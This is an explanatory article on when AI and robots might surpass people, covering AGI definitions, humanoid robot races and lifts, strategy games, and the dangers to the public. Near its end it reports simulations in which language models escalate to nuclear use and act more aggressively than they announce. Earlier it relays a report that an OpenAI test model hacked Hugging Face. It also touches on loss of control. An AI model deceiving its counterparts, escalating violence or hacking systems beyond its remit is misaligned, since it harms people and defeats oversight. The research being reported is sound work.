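# When AI systems might surpass human strength and strategy, and the danger to the public

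## What counts as superhuman, and how a forecast of it is stated

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the robots some of them control, already do certain things better than any person. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when these systems will outperform every person at most of what people do, and they argue about how much danger the public would then face. The forecasts concern both physical and strategic capability. Physical capability is force, speed, endurance and dexterity. Strategic capability is skill at reaching goals against opponents or obstacles, by planning, persuading, forecasting or hacking.

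Machines' physical abilities have advanced very unevenly. Engines and cranes surpassed human strength long ago. In August 2026 a humanoid robot (one with a roughly human form) ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's human record, according to NDTV's *Faster Than Usain Bolt, Chinese Robot's 100-Metre Sprint Beats Humanity's Best*. But no machine does general physical work as people do, coping with settings as different as a kitchen, a building site and a hospital ward.

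Forecasts of when AI will reach general superhuman intelligence differ by decades. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports two views. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects AI to need years, if not decades, just to match human skills across the board. They differ partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because Kokotajlo's group is forecasting superintelligence while West is forecasting human-level skill.

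### Narrow and general superhuman performance

Superhuman performance means doing a stated task better than the best people do it. A narrowly superhuman system does this in one or a few tasks, and a generally superhuman system does it in nearly all. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by both the breadth of tasks they can do and the depth of their performance. The depth scale starts at "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" stand for the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" means better than 100% of people.

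Morris and colleagues would compare an AI system's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so "Competent" is a higher standard than it sounds. A system's general rating depends on the level it reaches on most tasks, so a system with a modest general rating can still be superhuman at some of them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this to be true of the first artificial general intelligence.

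Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, though forecasters often use a higher or lower threshold. Genewein and colleagues require only the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place that definition at their "Exceptional" level, two levels above the "Competent" level that they think fits many other definitions. Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 may therefore be predicting quite different events.

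Most of these definitions also leave out physical ability, so a forecast date for AGI usually doesn't predict when robots could do jobs such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general, but they do not require it. One exception they discuss is a set of tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

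Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), similarly defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, he wrote, and leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call it recursive self-improvement when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

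Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument also depends on each round of improvement making the next one possible at a similar or greater pace. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in finite systems typically turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point growth would slow for AI research.

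In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Small changes in wording can greatly change this standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the threshold at AI that is substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. Under a strict reading, a system would not qualify if humans remained better at even one task.

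### Four machines measured against the definitions

A construction crane lifts far more than any person, so it is narrowly superhuman in one component of physical capability. It has no strategic capability, because a human operator decides what to lift and where to put it. It also isn't AI, and people don't treat its lifting force as an AI milestone.

The chess program Stockfish is narrowly superhuman in strategic capability, and Morris and colleagues place it at their top level. They place Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower. Beating a champion in a match is evidence of great skill, but it does not prove that a machine plays better than every human. Good saw a related problem in the 1960s, when he noted that a program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with only a stored opening trap. He thought such a win hollow and suggested shuffling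 the pieces on the back rank to make memorised openings useless.

Outside such games, the word "superhuman" is harder to apply. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) formally defines a superhuman AGI by comparison with a representative rational human player. The AGI must outperform that player in at least one game and do no worse in any other. Human experts must also judge that its strategy is never below average. Their judgment is useful in a trade negotiation, where both sides can gain and there is no single score to compare, though requiring it seems odd in chess, where the result shows who played better. Much everyday strategy is more like the negotiation than like chess.

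The sprinting robot is superhuman at running 100 metres in a straight line on two legs. The claim depends heavily on the restriction to two legs, because machines on wheels have long been far faster, as Tom's Hardware acknowledges in *Humanoid robots shatter Usain Bolt's 100m record*. The robot would no longer qualify as superhuman if the task included a controlled stop, since it finished its first record run by crashing into a padded wall. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that robot builders regard sprinting as the easy part of their problem.

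An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. Genewein and colleagues include in their list of feats from 2026 a search by OpenAI's AI for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it, and drafted repairs. This strategic capability has practical consequences because attackers can use such a list as well as the people fixing the flaws can.

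The count does not show whether it is superhuman. To find out, someone would have to give the best human team the same code and the same amount of time, and decide which tools the team may use. Morris and colleagues leave open which tools to allow, though for self-driving cars they lean towards comparing the car with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions such as "better than humans" don't specify which tasks to test, how to combine the scores or what counts as success. Whoever claims to have met such a definition therefore chooses the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to limit that choice with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The taxonomy could help with disputes over AGI, but it would not help with robots because it covers only cognition.

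### Superhuman strength and four thresholds

"Superhuman strength" can mean raw force, which machines have had for generations. It can also mean force in a body that shares rooms with people, climbs their stairs and handles their belongings, which is much harder to build. Chess players use "strength" to mean skill. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, which is unrelated to physical force or skill at winning. A warning that AI will be "stronger than us" could refer to any of these. The danger depends on which is meant, since a powerful robot arm can injure people within its reach, while an AI skilled at hacking can harm people on another continent.

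Public debate also confuses four thresholds: beating a record, matching a worker, outplanning an organisation and outperforming humanity as a whole.

Beating a record takes one success at one task, under conditions that the organisers choose. The record stands however many attempts failed.

To match a worker, a machine has to be reliable across a whole job, including the dull parts and the surprises. OpenAI's charter sets a similar standard, but its phrase "most economically valuable work" covers a large share of the workforce rather than a single employee. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do rather than whether it is deployed, because legal, social and ethical obstacles may keep a capable system out of a job. Employment figures are therefore a poor test of whether AI can match a worker.

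Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete version of outplanning an organisation. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on tools, they could first build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever win the comparison. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise reserves the term "superintelligence" for intellectual feats beyond any person or group of people.

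Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, described the bar to CBS News as AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people combined. It is hard to see how anyone would test this, because humanity has never worked on one problem as a single team.

Well-known definitions do not fit these thresholds neatly. Good compared his machine with any one man, however clever, which is a standard well above an ordinary worker and well below a large organisation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, describes in its petition AI that can "significantly outperform all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, which could mean each person individually or everyone combined.

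AI could also cross the thresholds through greater numbers, without each system getting steadily smarter. A developer can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, and run as many copies as the available computers allow. A large enough group of worker-level systems might outplan a company before any single copy could beat the best human expert. Genewein and colleagues list such groups among four possible routes to superintelligence. Robots can't be copied this way because someone has to build each body, which is another reason to keep the dates for physical and strategic superiority separate.

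### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that people can later check has five parts: the event, the way of judging whether it has happened, the probability, the date and any conditions. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He gave an event, a probability and a date, but no test for deciding whether a machine qualified. The century ended without a plausible candidate, so the test wasn't needed, but it would have been if someone had presented a doubtful one.

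In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that people will probably not agree on the month or even the year AGI arrives. If he is right, no one could clearly show that a forecast of AGI was wrong unless the forecast named a test.

| Forecast | Event | Test | Probability | Date | Conditions |
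|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine exists | None | Over 50% | Within the twentieth century | None |
| AI Futures Project, as CBS News reports it | Superintelligence emerges | None | "Could", with no figure | Within 1 to 10 years | None |
| Tegmark, in CBS News | People lose control | None | Well above 50% | In the next few decades | An unrestrained race to build billions of superintelligent robots |

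Tegmark's condition is easy to lose in retelling. Without it, his statement becomes an unqualified prediction of disaster, which he did not make.

Most forecasts reach the public as a single year, usually the median. For example, a forecaster might think a robot that can clean any home as well as a professional cleaner has a 10% chance of existing by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. Her median forecast is 2040, the date by which she thinks the robot is as likely as not to exist. She still sees a 25% chance that it will not exist by 2060.

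For a group, the median is the middle answer. If Ana and four colleagues have medians of 2030, 2034, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the group's median is 2040, while the average is about 2053. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median also doesn't show that the answers span seventy years. Panels often include superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and their median can differ from that of specialists. Genewein and colleagues warn that where growth compounds, the margins of error widen so fast that a median may be of little use for decisions.

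A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event happens. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone will ever build the cleaning robot, and his median year is 2045 if someone does. His overall probability that it will be built by 2045 is half of 60%, or 30%, while Ana's is more than 50%, even though the years they give are close. His overall probability reaches 50% only when his conditional probability reaches about 83%, which could be decades later. If he put the chance of anyone ever building the robot at 40%, his overall probability would never reach 50%, so he would have no overall median.

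Other dates come from extending a trend, such as the growth in AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. If the horizon stood at two hours and doubled every six months (its doubling time), it would reach eight hours after one year and 32 hours after two. Such a forecast is uncertain because the doubling may not continue and the tasks may not resemble real work.

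### Three sources of danger

An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a robot arm hitting a person its sensors missed. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI, such as a criminal using an agent to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is most worrying when the system is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

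Morris and colleagues expected that, below their "Expert" level of general AI, risks would come mostly from human actions, and that many of the extreme risks would emerge at the "Exceptional" and superintelligent levels. That ordering is only a rough guide. Superintelligence does not yet exist, but CBS News reports that an AI model that OpenAI was testing has already gone rogue and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

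## Physical tests: robots measured against human force, speed and endurance

Engineers test a robot's physical ability on laboratory benches, in races and in staged contests. Bench tests give the most exact numbers, but peak torque, which robot makers like to quote, is a poor guide to strength. Torque is the turning force at a joint, measured in newton metres (Nm). One newton metre is the turning force of a one-newton push, about the weight of a 100-gram apple, at the end of a one-metre lever.

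### Why peak torque misleads

*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) argues that a robot's joint is at human level only if it can sustain enough torque at the speeds and angles people use. Suppose a robot's knee can produce twice the torque of a human knee, but only while it is almost still. The robot could hold a deep crouch with a heavy load on its back, but it could not run, because running takes torque while the knee is turning fast.

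Gears are one reason that few robot joints are strong, fast and easy to push back all at once. A gearbox that cuts a motor's speed to a fiftieth multiplies its torque by almost fifty, so the joint becomes stronger but slower. It also becomes harder to push from outside, because the motor's inertia felt at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio. If the joint hits a person, it gives way slowly, which can make the collision more dangerous.

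Heat is the other main limit. A motor can exceed its sustainable torque only briefly before it overheats. Peak figures often reflect bursts of less than half a second, according to Sunbeam, but climbing stairs or lifting boxes takes minutes.

Sunbeam's Human-Level Actuation Score combines six factors for each joint in each task. "Actuation" here means the motors and gears that move the joints.

| Factor | What it measures | Usual weight |
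|---|---|---|
| Range of motion | Share of the angles needed for the task that the joint can reach | 10% |
| Degrees of freedom | Share of the necessary directions of movement that the robot can drive independently | 10% |
| Torque and power | Share of the human effort that the joint can match at the same angle and speed | 50% |
| Torque bandwidth | How quickly the joint follows changing torque commands | 10% |
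| Efficiency | How much electrical power becomes movement, relative to a target | 10% |
| Heat | How much of the necessary torque the joint can sustain without overheating | 10% |

The overall score is the sum of w × u × s over every task and joint, where w is the task's importance, u is the joint's share of the mechanical work in that task, and s is the weighted total of the six factors. Testers must fix the weights before they start so that nobody can choose flattering ones afterwards.

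Sunbeam uses the ankle in walking as an example. The ankle does most of its work when the foot pushes off, turning at 8 to 12 radians per second (equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.9 full turns per second). The robot's ankle matches the human torque at 8, 9 and 10 radians per second and falls short at 11 and 12. Because power is torque multiplied by speed, it passes and fails the power test at the same speeds. The three speeds it passes account for 54.6% of the human power, so it scores 0.546 for that factor. Combined with the other five factors, this gives the ankle a score of 0.758. The whole robot scores 0.671 for walking, 0.539 for stairs and 0.687 for reaching. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is 0.636.

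This robot is a made-up example that Sunbeam uses to show the arithmetic. The example's human figures are also doubtful. It lists human ankle torque as 30 to 34 Nm, but biomechanical data earlier in the same paper give 90 to 143 Nm for a 75 kg man. Against those data, the robot's 27 to 36 Nm would fail at every speed, and its total would drop to about 0.58.

Sunbeam interprets the total as roughly 64% of human capability, which seems generous. On stairs, the robot's hip matches human torque and power over only 8.5% of the relevant effort, yet it scores 0.530 because it does well on the easier factors. The score also can't show that a robot is superhuman, because every factor has a maximum of 1, the level of a representative man. It rates each joint separately and doesn't measure whether the robot can coordinate them or recover from a push.

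### An arm built to human measurements

In *RAIPAL*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a seven-jointed robot arm at KAIST, a South Korean research university. They based its targets on published measurements of men. Each target is the measured group's mean plus one standard deviation, a level that about one man in six would exceed.

Their calculation for the shoulder shows how they turned human data into a target. In one group of young men, the mean torque for pulling the raised arm back down was 1.23 Nm per kilogram of body weight, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The sum is 1.44, which gives 115.2 Nm for a man of 80 kg. Holding up the weight of his own outstretched arm takes 12.804 Nm of that. His reach from shoulder to fingertips is 0.792 metres, so the force left over at the hand is:

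(115.2 − 12.804) / 0.792 = 129.3 N

The team rounded this to 129 N, about the weight of a 13 kg load. The robot's shoulder produces 287 N, more than twice as much. The robot also exceeds the force target at five of the other six joints, from 6% above the target for turning the forearm to more than three times the target for rotating the shoulder. It falls just short in bending the wrist, reaching 78.6 N against a target of 79 N.

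These force figures come from peak torque, which the upper-arm motors can hold for 26 seconds. The speeds in the comparison match the motors' no-load speeds. The comparison therefore uses separate peaks for force and speed, which Sunbeam warns against. The demonstrations are better evidence because the arm had to produce force while it moved.

In the heaviest demonstration, a single arm repeatedly moved two 10 kg discs for 60 seconds, including with the arm stretched outward, where a load is hardest to carry. In the longest, each of two arms moved a 5 kg disc for 25 minutes without any motor overheating. In a pitching motion, the end of the arm reached 20.6 metres per second, about 130% of an average human speed. The arm also hammered ten nails with seven blows each, and the team saw no damage. The team repeated each demonstration up to ten times.

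Few robot arms are good at both lifting and throwing. AthenaZero, a robot that Kim and colleagues use for comparison, throws at 31 metres per second with the help of its trunk but can lift only 3 kg. The KAIST arm does both partly through an elbow linkage that gives more torque when the elbow is bent and more speed when it is straight, much as a human elbow does. During the 20 kg lift the elbow produced over 100 Nm, more than a fixed gear chosen for the throwing speed could have delivered.

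For endurance, the team compared how long each robot joint could hold a load before reaching its temperature limit with a published curve of how long people can. People can hold up to 15% of their maximum almost indefinitely, but their endurance falls quickly above that. The robot's joints outlast people's over almost the whole range of loads. This result comes from a model of motor heating fitted to measurements. It covers only single joints, not a day's work or battery life.

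The KAIST results are good evidence that motors and gears can now make a robot arm at least as strong as most men's. They don't show superhuman strength, because the targets were based on a fairly strong man, not the strongest. They also don't show skill, because the arm has no hand and the engineers designed every movement in advance. The team has not yet built the arm into a complete humanoid, which would have to keep its balance while lifting.

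### Races

Only 6 of 21 robots finished the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots in 2025, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. The fastest man that day took about 1 hour and 2 minutes, according to *Ludzie i roboty wystartowali w jednym maratonie. Kto wygrał?* by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. Some robots ran with technicians holding them on a harness.

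A year later Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set a month earlier, is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Another Honor robot finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person steered it by remote control, and the scoring rules favoured robots that navigated on their own. About 40% of the entrants did, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Both runs are equally valid tests of the robots' physical ability, but only the winning run also tested navigation.

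Honor's engineers gave Lightning a liquid-cooling system because heat is a serious problem over 21 kilometres. Falls were common. One robot fell flat at the start and another hit a barrier. BGR reports that teams could pick up fallen robots, and that Lightning itself needed help getting up after a collision near the finish, so it set its record time with human help. In *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, Zhang and Chen (2026) quote the engineer in charge of Tiangong Ultra, who says his team trains its robots to get back on their feet quickly.

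At the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, two robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds on the opening day. Lightning finished just behind it in 9.47. Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86 seconds three days later and 8.64 seconds in the final the next day, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

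Robots also beat human times over longer distances. The results below come mainly from Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), and the human time for 1,500 metres comes from Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. Global Times is a state newspaper and Beijing hosted the event, so both had reasons to make the robots look good.

| Distance | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
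|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |

In 2025 the best robots were slower than many amateur runners at all four distances, but in 2026 they were faster than anyone alive. Two-legged robots are therefore narrowly superhuman over longer prepared courses as well as in the sprint.

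The rob and human results are less comparable than the table suggests. Global Times itself notes that rules and conditions differ. Engineers can also rebuild a robot between races. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres, before the Games. Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* notes that the Reuters report of that run gave neither the timing method nor the robot's level of autonomy.

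Stopping is a bigger problem than any of these. The first record run ended in a crash, and several finalists in the 100 metres, including the winner, also hit the padded barrier beyond the line. Some gave off sparks, staff used fire extinguishers, and almost all the robots left on stretchers, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*. Tiangong Ultra weighs 75 kg and can exceed 17 metres per second, its developers told Reuters (*After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work*). At that speed it has about 11 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as if it had fallen from almost 15 metres. A machine like this would be dangerous in a crowd even if its software had no aims, and more speed would increase the danger.

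Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone because balance, impacts and control all get harder to manage as speed increases. He added, in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), that the fall afterwards raised more difficult questions about whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working. The relay at the Games provided some evidence on these questions. Four robots had to hand over a baton on a track 2.1 metres wide, where large robots on preset paths could easily collide, and only one team completed the race.

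### Lifting and pulling

Robots did far worse in the weightlifting, an event new to the Games in 2026. The lifts started at 15 kg, according to CCTV News' *视频丨首个人形机器人举重冠军诞生* (2026), and 16 kg was enough to win. The empty bar in men's Olympic weightlifting weighs 20 kg. One robot lifted its bar overhead, began to shake, dropped the bar and fell head first onto the judges' table, according to iefimerida's *Ρομπότ αρσιβαρίστας κατέρρευσε στο τραπέζι των κριτών, το πήραν με φορείο*.

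The robot that won the weightlifting raised less with its whole body than the KAIST arm moved on its own. Xue Qingheng, a competitor in the half-marathon, had said that robots have "the body of Mike Tyson" but lack a brain to match, and this result casts doubt on the part about the body. The robot and the arm are different machines, so the gap could have several causes, but balance and grip are likely ones. A robot lifting a weight overhead has to stay upright while it holds the load, and its hands can carry only so much.

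The tug-of-war was more impressive. Two robots pulled against two others along a lane 12 metres long. The rules banned spikes, and a team lost if any robot stepped outside the lane or touched the ground with anything but its feet. Global Times' *Precision and power* (2026) reports that a 39 kg robot named Xingzhe Taishan won the class for robots under 40 kg. It sensed the pull on the rope and adjusted its stance without human intervention. An engineer from the team that took silver with its larger Tiangong robots said that one of these robots could apply about 500 newtons in the laboratory, roughly the weight of a 51 kg person. His team had fitted it with a special hand for heavy loads and a ballast vest.

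According to the developers, tug-of-war is harder than weightlifting because the load keeps changing. The upper body has to absorb the opponent's pull while the legs move to cancel it. The robots learned this from recordings of human athletes and hundreds of millions of simulated attempts. They could still easily lose their balance under load. *Robots win tug‑of‑war before dramatic tumble at Beijing robot games* (2026), a People's Daily Online video, shows one team winning its bout and then toppling over. The robots pulled only against each other, so nobody knows how they would have done against a human pair of the same weight.

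### Hands, ball games and housework

A robot needs dexterity to be useful in a kitchen, even if it is faster and stronger than any human. The Games tested dexterity with pitch-pot, a traditional Chinese game in which the robot picks a thin arrow from a rack and throws it into a pot 1.5 metres away. A small error in the grip sends the arrow off course. The winning team, from the company AgiBot, had its robot pick up the arrow with one hand and throw it with the other, so that the throwing grip was always the same. This shows how much a fixed task helps, since engineers can design around the hardest step when the pot stays in place and the arrows are alike.

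Table tennis, another new event, takes away some of that help because the ball comes back differently each time. The robots played one another, as they did in football, so the results rank them against other robots, not people. The maker of the T2, a football robot, said it took 100 milliseconds to go from seeing the goal to deciding where to shoot, which is very quick, but deciding fast is only one part of playing well.

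The events closest to ordinary work were the 21 that simulated homes, restaurants, shops, factories and similar settings. Some lasted 20 to 30 minutes. In the home event, a robot had to tidy objects, handle clothes, accept a new instruction partway through and then resume its earlier task. Reuters reports that judges of the everyday events considered whether a robot would solve its buyer's problems. Robots from the Chinese company Galbot won the home, restaurant and retail events without human control.

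These wins are stronger evidence of general physical ability than the sprint record, because the robots had to link many different actions and cope with interruptions. It is hard to tell how strong the evidence is, because Global Times names the winners but doesn't report what share of the chores they completed or how long a person would take to do the same ones. Galbot's founder, Wang He, acknowledged the main weakness, which could affect a robot in any home it hasn't worked in before. He said robots can handle clothes after training on the right data, but their success rate may drop when the objects or surroundings are unfamiliar.

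Outside competition, the makers of Tiangong Ultra have had modest results. Their smaller robot Omni climbed from the first floor to the seventeenth in an internal test, and another of their robots has lifted boxes of 8 to 12 kg onto shelves at an engine factory in Beijing. The factory calls this work an early-stage exploration, according to Reuters. The engineer behind the sprint record told Reuters that he first aimed to make the body reliable enough for everyday use, and that the AI for complex tasks would take longer.

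A test comparing robots with people at such work would need to give a robot and a competent adult the same list of chores in a home that neither had seen before, and count the finished tasks, breakages and calls for help. The home event in Beijing included chores and interruptions, but no human competed.

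## Strategic tests: AI matched against people in games, persuasion, forecasting and hacking

People and AI systems compete directly far more often in strategy than in housework, since a game or a debate needs only a screen. No single test covers all of strategic capability, so researchers separately test how well AI can beat an opponent under fixed rules, change people's minds, predict events and break into computer networks. AI has clearly passed the best people at several games, and it has beaten skilled people at written persuasion. Forecasters still argue about whether AI has passed them, and the main hacking test relies on an estimate of how long a person would take.

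### From chess to games with hidden pieces

Nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Generals, negotiators and investors rarely have such complete information, so researchers moved on to games in which each side hides some information from the other.

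Stratego is an extreme example of a game with hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and reveals a piece's type only when it fights, and whoever captures the enemy flag wins. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, where programs had already beaten top professionals. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that played at the level of human experts. It ranked third among players on the games site Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the best human players were still better.

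Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that their program Ataraxos has overtaken the best human players at Stratego. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers paid Niemeijer extra for every win and draw. They also told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. At the 2025 world championship, other visitors played Ataraxos 40 times and won twice.

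This series is much better evidence than a single famous match. The opponent was arguably the best in the world and had time and money to prepare, and the series was long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial effort had spent millions on computing without overtaking the best players.

Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and shifted towards the decisions that led to wins. Its opponent improved at the same rate, so the two were always well matched.

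Hidden pieces make self-play harder. If a player attacks only with strong pieces, her opponent learns to run from every attack, and she can then profit by bluffing with a weak one. If she bluffs too often, the opponent stops running. The best move therefore depends partly on what she would have done with different pieces, and two copies of a program that keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the same strategies. Sokota and colleagues let the program make large adjustments early in training but strongly discouraged extreme strategies. They then reduced both the adjustments and the restraint together, which kept learning stable.

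Ataraxos also searches ahead during a match. A separate neural network, trained on the self-play games, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The program samples likely arrangements of the pieces from those estimates, plays its candidate moves forward under each one, and shifts its choice towards the moves that turn out best.

Search can provide much of a game-playing program's strength, even on an ordinary computer. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play by Obscuro, a program that ran on consumer hardware and used Stockfish's method of evaluating positions.

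Self-play without search has also worked, in the online war game Generals.io. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. It still lost more than a third of the games in the shorter series, so a superhuman player can lose quite often when a game involves hidden information.

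The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, making and breaking alliances in private talks. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that a program reached human-level play in 2022 by combining language with strategic reasoning. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that programs had already become superhuman at versions without communication. Negotiation was apparently the harder part, although language models have improved greatly since 2022.

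### Why winning a war is harder than winning a war game

All these learning programs depend on playing a game many times, quickly. The Stratego simulator can update the game millions of times a second, and the Generals.io simulator runs at more than 40 million frames a second on one chip. A government can't use this method to find the best opening in a real war, because it can't fight the same war repeatedly.

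An AI system can't build an exact simulator of politics, because politics has no complete list of legal moves. An opponent may recruit an ally, leak a document or change the law. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as winning, while a Stratego player only has to capture a flag. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Some military and commercial problems probably qualify, such as moving supplies or bidding in an auction, but persuading a wavering ally does not.

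### Simulated crises between language models

Researchers can't rerun a real crisis, so some have language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, play out invented ones. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

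On every turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither player saw the other's action until both had chosen. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and told only the player whose action it had changed.

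| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It was so restrained without a deadline that its opponents learned to exploit this, but with a deadline it escalated sharply near the end and beat opponents that had predicted restraint. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident intensified an already extreme action by GPT-5.2.

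No model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. The models could also be deceptive. In the middle range of escalation, Claude's actions were more aggressive than its announcements 70% of the time.

Other simulations had broadly similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment simulating a 14-day crisis, in which every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over its course. Another experiment compared models with national-security experts in an imagined conflict between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

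These results don't show whether AI is better or worse than people at handling a crisis. In Payne's games the models played only one another, so Claude's eight wins compare it only with two other models. Every game ended with a winner, whereas both sides in a real crisis can do well by avoiding war. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He also ran all the games in English.

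The results may also be fragile. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which models made different decisions when given a reworded prompt, or even the same prompt again. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of conflict between states run by models, does not claim that the models behave as human leaders or states would.

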